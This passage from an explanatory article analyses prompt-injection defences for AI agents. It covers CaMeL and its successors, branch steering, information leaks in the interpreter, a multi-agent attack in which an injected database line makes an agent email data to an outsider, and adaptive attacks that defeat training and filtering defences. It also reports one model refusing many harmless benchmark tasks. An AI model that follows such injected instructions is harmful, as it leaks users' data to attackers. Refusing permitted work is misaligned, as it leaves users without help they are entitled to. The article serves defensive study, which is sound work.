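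In another banking task, the agent must read a file and follow its instructions precisely. With the policies off, the planning model sometimes wrote a program that had a branch for every tool and chose among them based on the file's text. This can complete the task, but it lets whoever wrote the file control which tools the agent uses, which CaMeL is meant to prevent.

Even a more sensible program has branches. A security agent's program might disconnect a computer if an alert looks serious and close the alert if not. An attacker who controls the alert's text cannot add a third option but can push the agent towards either one. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this branch steering and shows that it works against agents that operate a computer through its screen. These agents kept at most 57% of their usual performance under a CaMeL-style design.

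CaMeL also does not check whether a summary is true. If a user asks for a summary of a report, the model that reads the report also sees any text an attacker has added. The summary could contain a false figure or, in an example from Tallam and Miller, repeat a hidden instruction to forward a file to an outside address. The agent makes no forbidden tool call, but the user may believe the summary and forward the file herself.

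### Policies and speed

Someone has to write a policy for every tool. Tallam and Miller warn that a large company with hundreds of tools will end up with inconsistent and duplicated rules. Their company sells security for AI agents, but the concern is reasonable because many companies already struggle to keep their file-sharing settings up to date. Peters-Gill and colleagues left the policies off, partly because any choice of policies would have been arbitrary. They therefore tested what the split between the models achieves, but not how well policies stop attacks such as the false address.

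A strict policy refuses many legitimate requests, but loosening it lets attacks through. Tallam and Miller propose sorting actions by risk. The agent could read a calendar after a basic check, would ask the user before moving a file if untrusted text had influenced the request, and would need stronger approval for a bank transfer. This would allow some of the tasks that CaMeL now refuses, but it relies on approval prompts, which users often accept without much thought.

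CaMeL is also significantly slower than defences that only change or filter the prompt, according to *ToolFence* (2026). It makes an extra model call to read each piece of untrusted text, so a request involving ten emails may need ten more calls.

### Flaws in and around the interpreter

CaMeL's protection depends on the interpreter labelling every value correctly, and Garby and colleagues found cases where it did not. In one simple case, the interpreter treated a sentence as trusted even though the program had inserted an untrusted value into it.

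A secret can also leak through a line that never runs. Suppose a program sets the variable "rich" to true, changes it to false if the user's bank balance is low, and then sends an email if "rich" is still true. Whoever receives the email learns that the balance is high. The interpreter should label "rich" as secret because its value depends on the balance, but it adds the label only when a line changes the variable. When the balance is high, that line doesn't run, so "rich" stays public and the interpreter allows the email. An attacker cannot normally write the agent's program, so they could exploit this flaw only if the program happened to have this structure.

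The interpreter also runs inside an ordinary Python loop that lets the planning model try again when a program fails. CaMeL does not track information in this loop. A secret can affect whether the interpreter blocks an attempt, so each attempt can reveal one yes-or-no fact about the secret, and enough attempts can reveal all of it.

Even if CaMeL's interpreter works perfectly, other software can leak data. CaMeL checks a tool call before making it but has no control over what the tool's servers do afterwards. In ReLeak, for example, Microsoft's background services sent data out after Copilot had saved a file. A policy might reasonably have allowed that save because the file went to the user's own storage. CaMeL also sends its prompts to a model server, as any other agent does, so it would not have protected those prompts from the breached hosts in the Dragos study.

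### Successors in 2026

Peters-Gill and colleagues found that agents which each run CaMeL can still be unsafe when they work together. In their demonstration, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. A coordinating agent got the data from a database agent and passed a summary to a third agent, which could send messages. The database contained an injected instruction to send the data to an outside email address as well.

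The first two agents followed their programs. But the coordinating agent put the summary into its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as trusted user input. The third agent's planning model read the injected line and added a step that emailed the data to the outsider. Every attack that got past CaMeL in the table of five models worked this way.

Multi-CaMeL fixes this by sending instructions and data between agents in separate fields. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains text from a tool, and data keeps its labels when it passes between agents. With multi-CaMeL, none of the 949 attacks succeeded against any of the five models. It lowered the completion rate on AssetOpsBench by another 3.2 points on average.

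CaMeL checks one call at a time, so an agent may work on a job for a long time before the interpreter blocks the final step. CaMeLoT checks the program before it runs. Suppose a company requires its incident team to approve any decision to disconnect a computer. CaMeLoT maps every order in which the program's steps could run and searches for a path that reaches the disconnection without an approval. If it finds one, it sends the path to the planning model, which can add the missing step. Nikolaou and colleagues deliberately made the map overestimate what loops can do, so CaMeLoT may reject some safe programs.

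Garby and colleagues rebuilt the interpreter from scratch and gave a computer-checked proof that it tracks information correctly. Roughly, the theorem guarantees that changing a secret does not change what an outsider can observe, except whether the program finishes. Developers still have to label their data sources correctly and put checks on the right tools.

Their agent, Randori, completed 36 of 48 banking runs with GPT-5.2 while its checks were on, twice as many as CaMeL with its policies on. It practises each program on simulated tools before running it on real data. The planning model can also approve a particular use of untrusted data in advance, such as paying the amount stated in a file. Only two of 1,296 attacks on Randori succeeded. Both replaced payment instructions, a kind of attack that CaMeL excludes. Turning off advance approval blocked this attack, but the two models that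 the researchers retested then completed fewer tasks.

### Products and simpler limits

Some of these ideas have reached products. In May 2026 Microsoft added a related system called FIDES to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) explains that FIDES labels each piece of content as trusted or untrusted and as public or private, and carries the labels through tool calls. Microsoft has also described prototypes for the command-line version of GitHub Copilot. One of its examples is the attack in which a public bug report exposed private code. Software can use the labels to detect when text from a private repository is about to appear in a public comment. FIDES is less strict than CaMeL in that it deliberately does not track secrets that leak through which branch a program takes.

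In Chrome's browsing agent, a separate model called the User Alignment Critic checks the actions the agent proposes. Google Cloud describes the critic as isolated and says CaMeL partly inspired it. But the critic is a language model, so it doesn't apply fixed rules as a CaMeL policy does.

Neither product fully implements CaMeL. SC Media's *Operating inside the lethal trifecta*, written in or after April 2026, reports that no mainstream agent software had adopted it. Likely reasons are that CaMeL makes agents less useful and that its policies take work to write.

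Developers can also limit an agent without building an interpreter. The same article describes the "Agents Rule of Two", which allows an agent at most two parts of Willison's "lethal trifecta". It broadens the part about sending data to include any outside change. David C likes an even simpler rule, that a model reading someone's text should have only that person's privileges. An assistant that opened a stranger's email would lose access to the user's files until it had finished with the email. This would have stopped EchoLeak, but would also prevent the assistant from comparing a supplier's email with the company's records.

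### Defences that train or filter

Most developers rely on training their models to ignore injections and on filters that detect them, since neither requires a new design. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 such defences, including two that address only jailbreaks. None proved robust. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most of the original evaluations had reported success rates near zero.

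The earlier tests had used fixed collections of attacks or weak automated ones. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence. In one method, a language model proposed many versions of an attack, a program scored the results, and the model then varied the best ones. These are some of the results for prompt injection:

| Defence | Method | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adapted attacks |
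|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 2% | 96% |
| PIGuard | Filters text with a separate classifier | – | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its tool calls | – | 95% |

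The attack succeeded against MELON 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the defence, and 95% of the time when the attacker knew how it worked. The researchers also held a contest with more than 500 people. Together, the contestants found a successful attack for every test case in a selected set, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of them.

These tests gave attackers advantages that many real ones lack, including plenty of computing power and, in attacks on filters, access to the filter's confidence scores. Someone who emails an injection to a stranger usually gets no such feedback, but anyone with their own account on a service can practise there, as researchers did with Copilot. Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as one layer of defence because these stop unsophisticated attacks.

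Five people worked on both the paper and CaMeL, so they had some interest in showing that other approaches fail. They did not include CaMeL among the 12. Its near-perfect results on AgentDojo come from tests against the kind of fixed attacks that the paper criticises, and a fair comparison would need equally determined attempts to break it.

### What a 1% success rate means

The newest models resist fixed attacks much better than older ones, as the rates of 0% for GPT-5.5 and 1.5% for Fable 5 show. But an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 1% rate and 500 attempts, this is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%:

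| Success rate per attempt | Chance of a success in 50 attempts | Chance of a success in 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39.5% | 99.3% |
| 0.1% | 4.9% | 39.4% |
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 4.9% |

GPT-5.5's score of zero is only partly reassuring, because it is compatible with a true attack success rate of up to 0.4%. At that rate, 500 independent attempts would have about an 87% chance of at least one success.

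In practice, attempts are not independent. A 1% average could mean that every attempt has a 1% chance, or that one attack in a hundred always works on a given model and the rest never do. In the second case, an attacker who sends the same email 500 times has only a 1% chance of success, because if the first email fails, the rest will too. Small variations on a failed trick are also likely to fail together, so a careless attacker's chance of succeeding at least once is probably well below 99%.

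A skilled attacker can do better than the formula suggests by learning from each failure, as the automated search did. The attacker can also spread the attempts over many victims. Five hundred emails with an average success rate of 1% will produce five successes on average, whether or not the attempts are independent. An injection on a public web page can reach many agents without further work. A Google study from April 2026, which SC Media cites, found that malicious injections on web pages increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

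David C recommends logging failed tool calls to catch repeated attempts early, because an attacker will probably have to refine an attack before it works. A fixed rule, such as never allowing an agent to email outsiders, will block these attempts no matter how many the attacker makes, unless the attacker finds a flaw in the software that enforces the rule.

### Can better models solve the problem?

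David C doubts that they can, because neither training nor markers give a model separate channels for instructions and data. He tells buyers to distrust any product that claims to stop prompt injection, and writes that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model. He also fears a repeat of SQL injection, which became widespread because developers built databases into many websites before protecting them. Those attacks peaked around 2010, and better practices became normal only after a decade of break-ins.

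The results for CaMeL are compatible with his argument. The reader can still follow an injection, as its false summaries show, but CaMeL prevents some of the consequences by giving the reader no access to the tools.

In *AI safety is not a model property*, published in their newsletter, now called AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more broadly that developers and policymakers wrongly treat safety as a feature of the model. They say this assumption leads companies to invest heavily in testing models and some safety advocates to call for limits on open ones. The Berkman Klein Center (2024), where Narayanan is a faculty associate, quotes their comparison between trying to build a model that can't be misused and trying to build a computer that nobody can use for bad purposes.

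The claim fits prompt injection well. The same request to forward a file is harmless if it comes from the user but harmful if it comes from a stranger's email. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang likewise point out that text that is harmless in an isolated chatbot can be dangerous to an agent that can change a database. A model can't reliably judge such a request unless the system around it tracks who sent it.

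*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to the essay, accepts many of its points but objects to the general rule. It argues that some safety measures work best in the model and others in the system or the setting where people use it, and that developers have to decide case by case.

The injection tests support the reply. GPT-5.5 completed more harmless tasks than GPT-4.1 and resisted every attack, while more than a third of the attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1. The two models differ in more than their training against injections, but the comparison shows that a model can become harder to attack without becoming less useful. CaMeL protected GPT-4.1 almost as well as GPT-5.5 resisted attacks on its own, but it makes agents fail at more of their users' tasks.

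Training has drawbacks too. Fable 5 refused many of AgentDojo's harmless tasks, possibly because it recognised a test of prompt injection. Users may also notice refusals more in their daily work than in a benchmark. But unlike a policy, training needs no effort from the company that deploys the agent. It can also help with false summaries, which CaMeL does not address.

How many defences a developer should add beyond training depends on the worst thing the agent could do. An assistant that drafts replies for a person to read may need little more than a well-trained model and a filter. If an agent can move money or publish software, even a rare failure may be unacceptable, so it is easier to justify defences that prevent the agent from completing some tasks.
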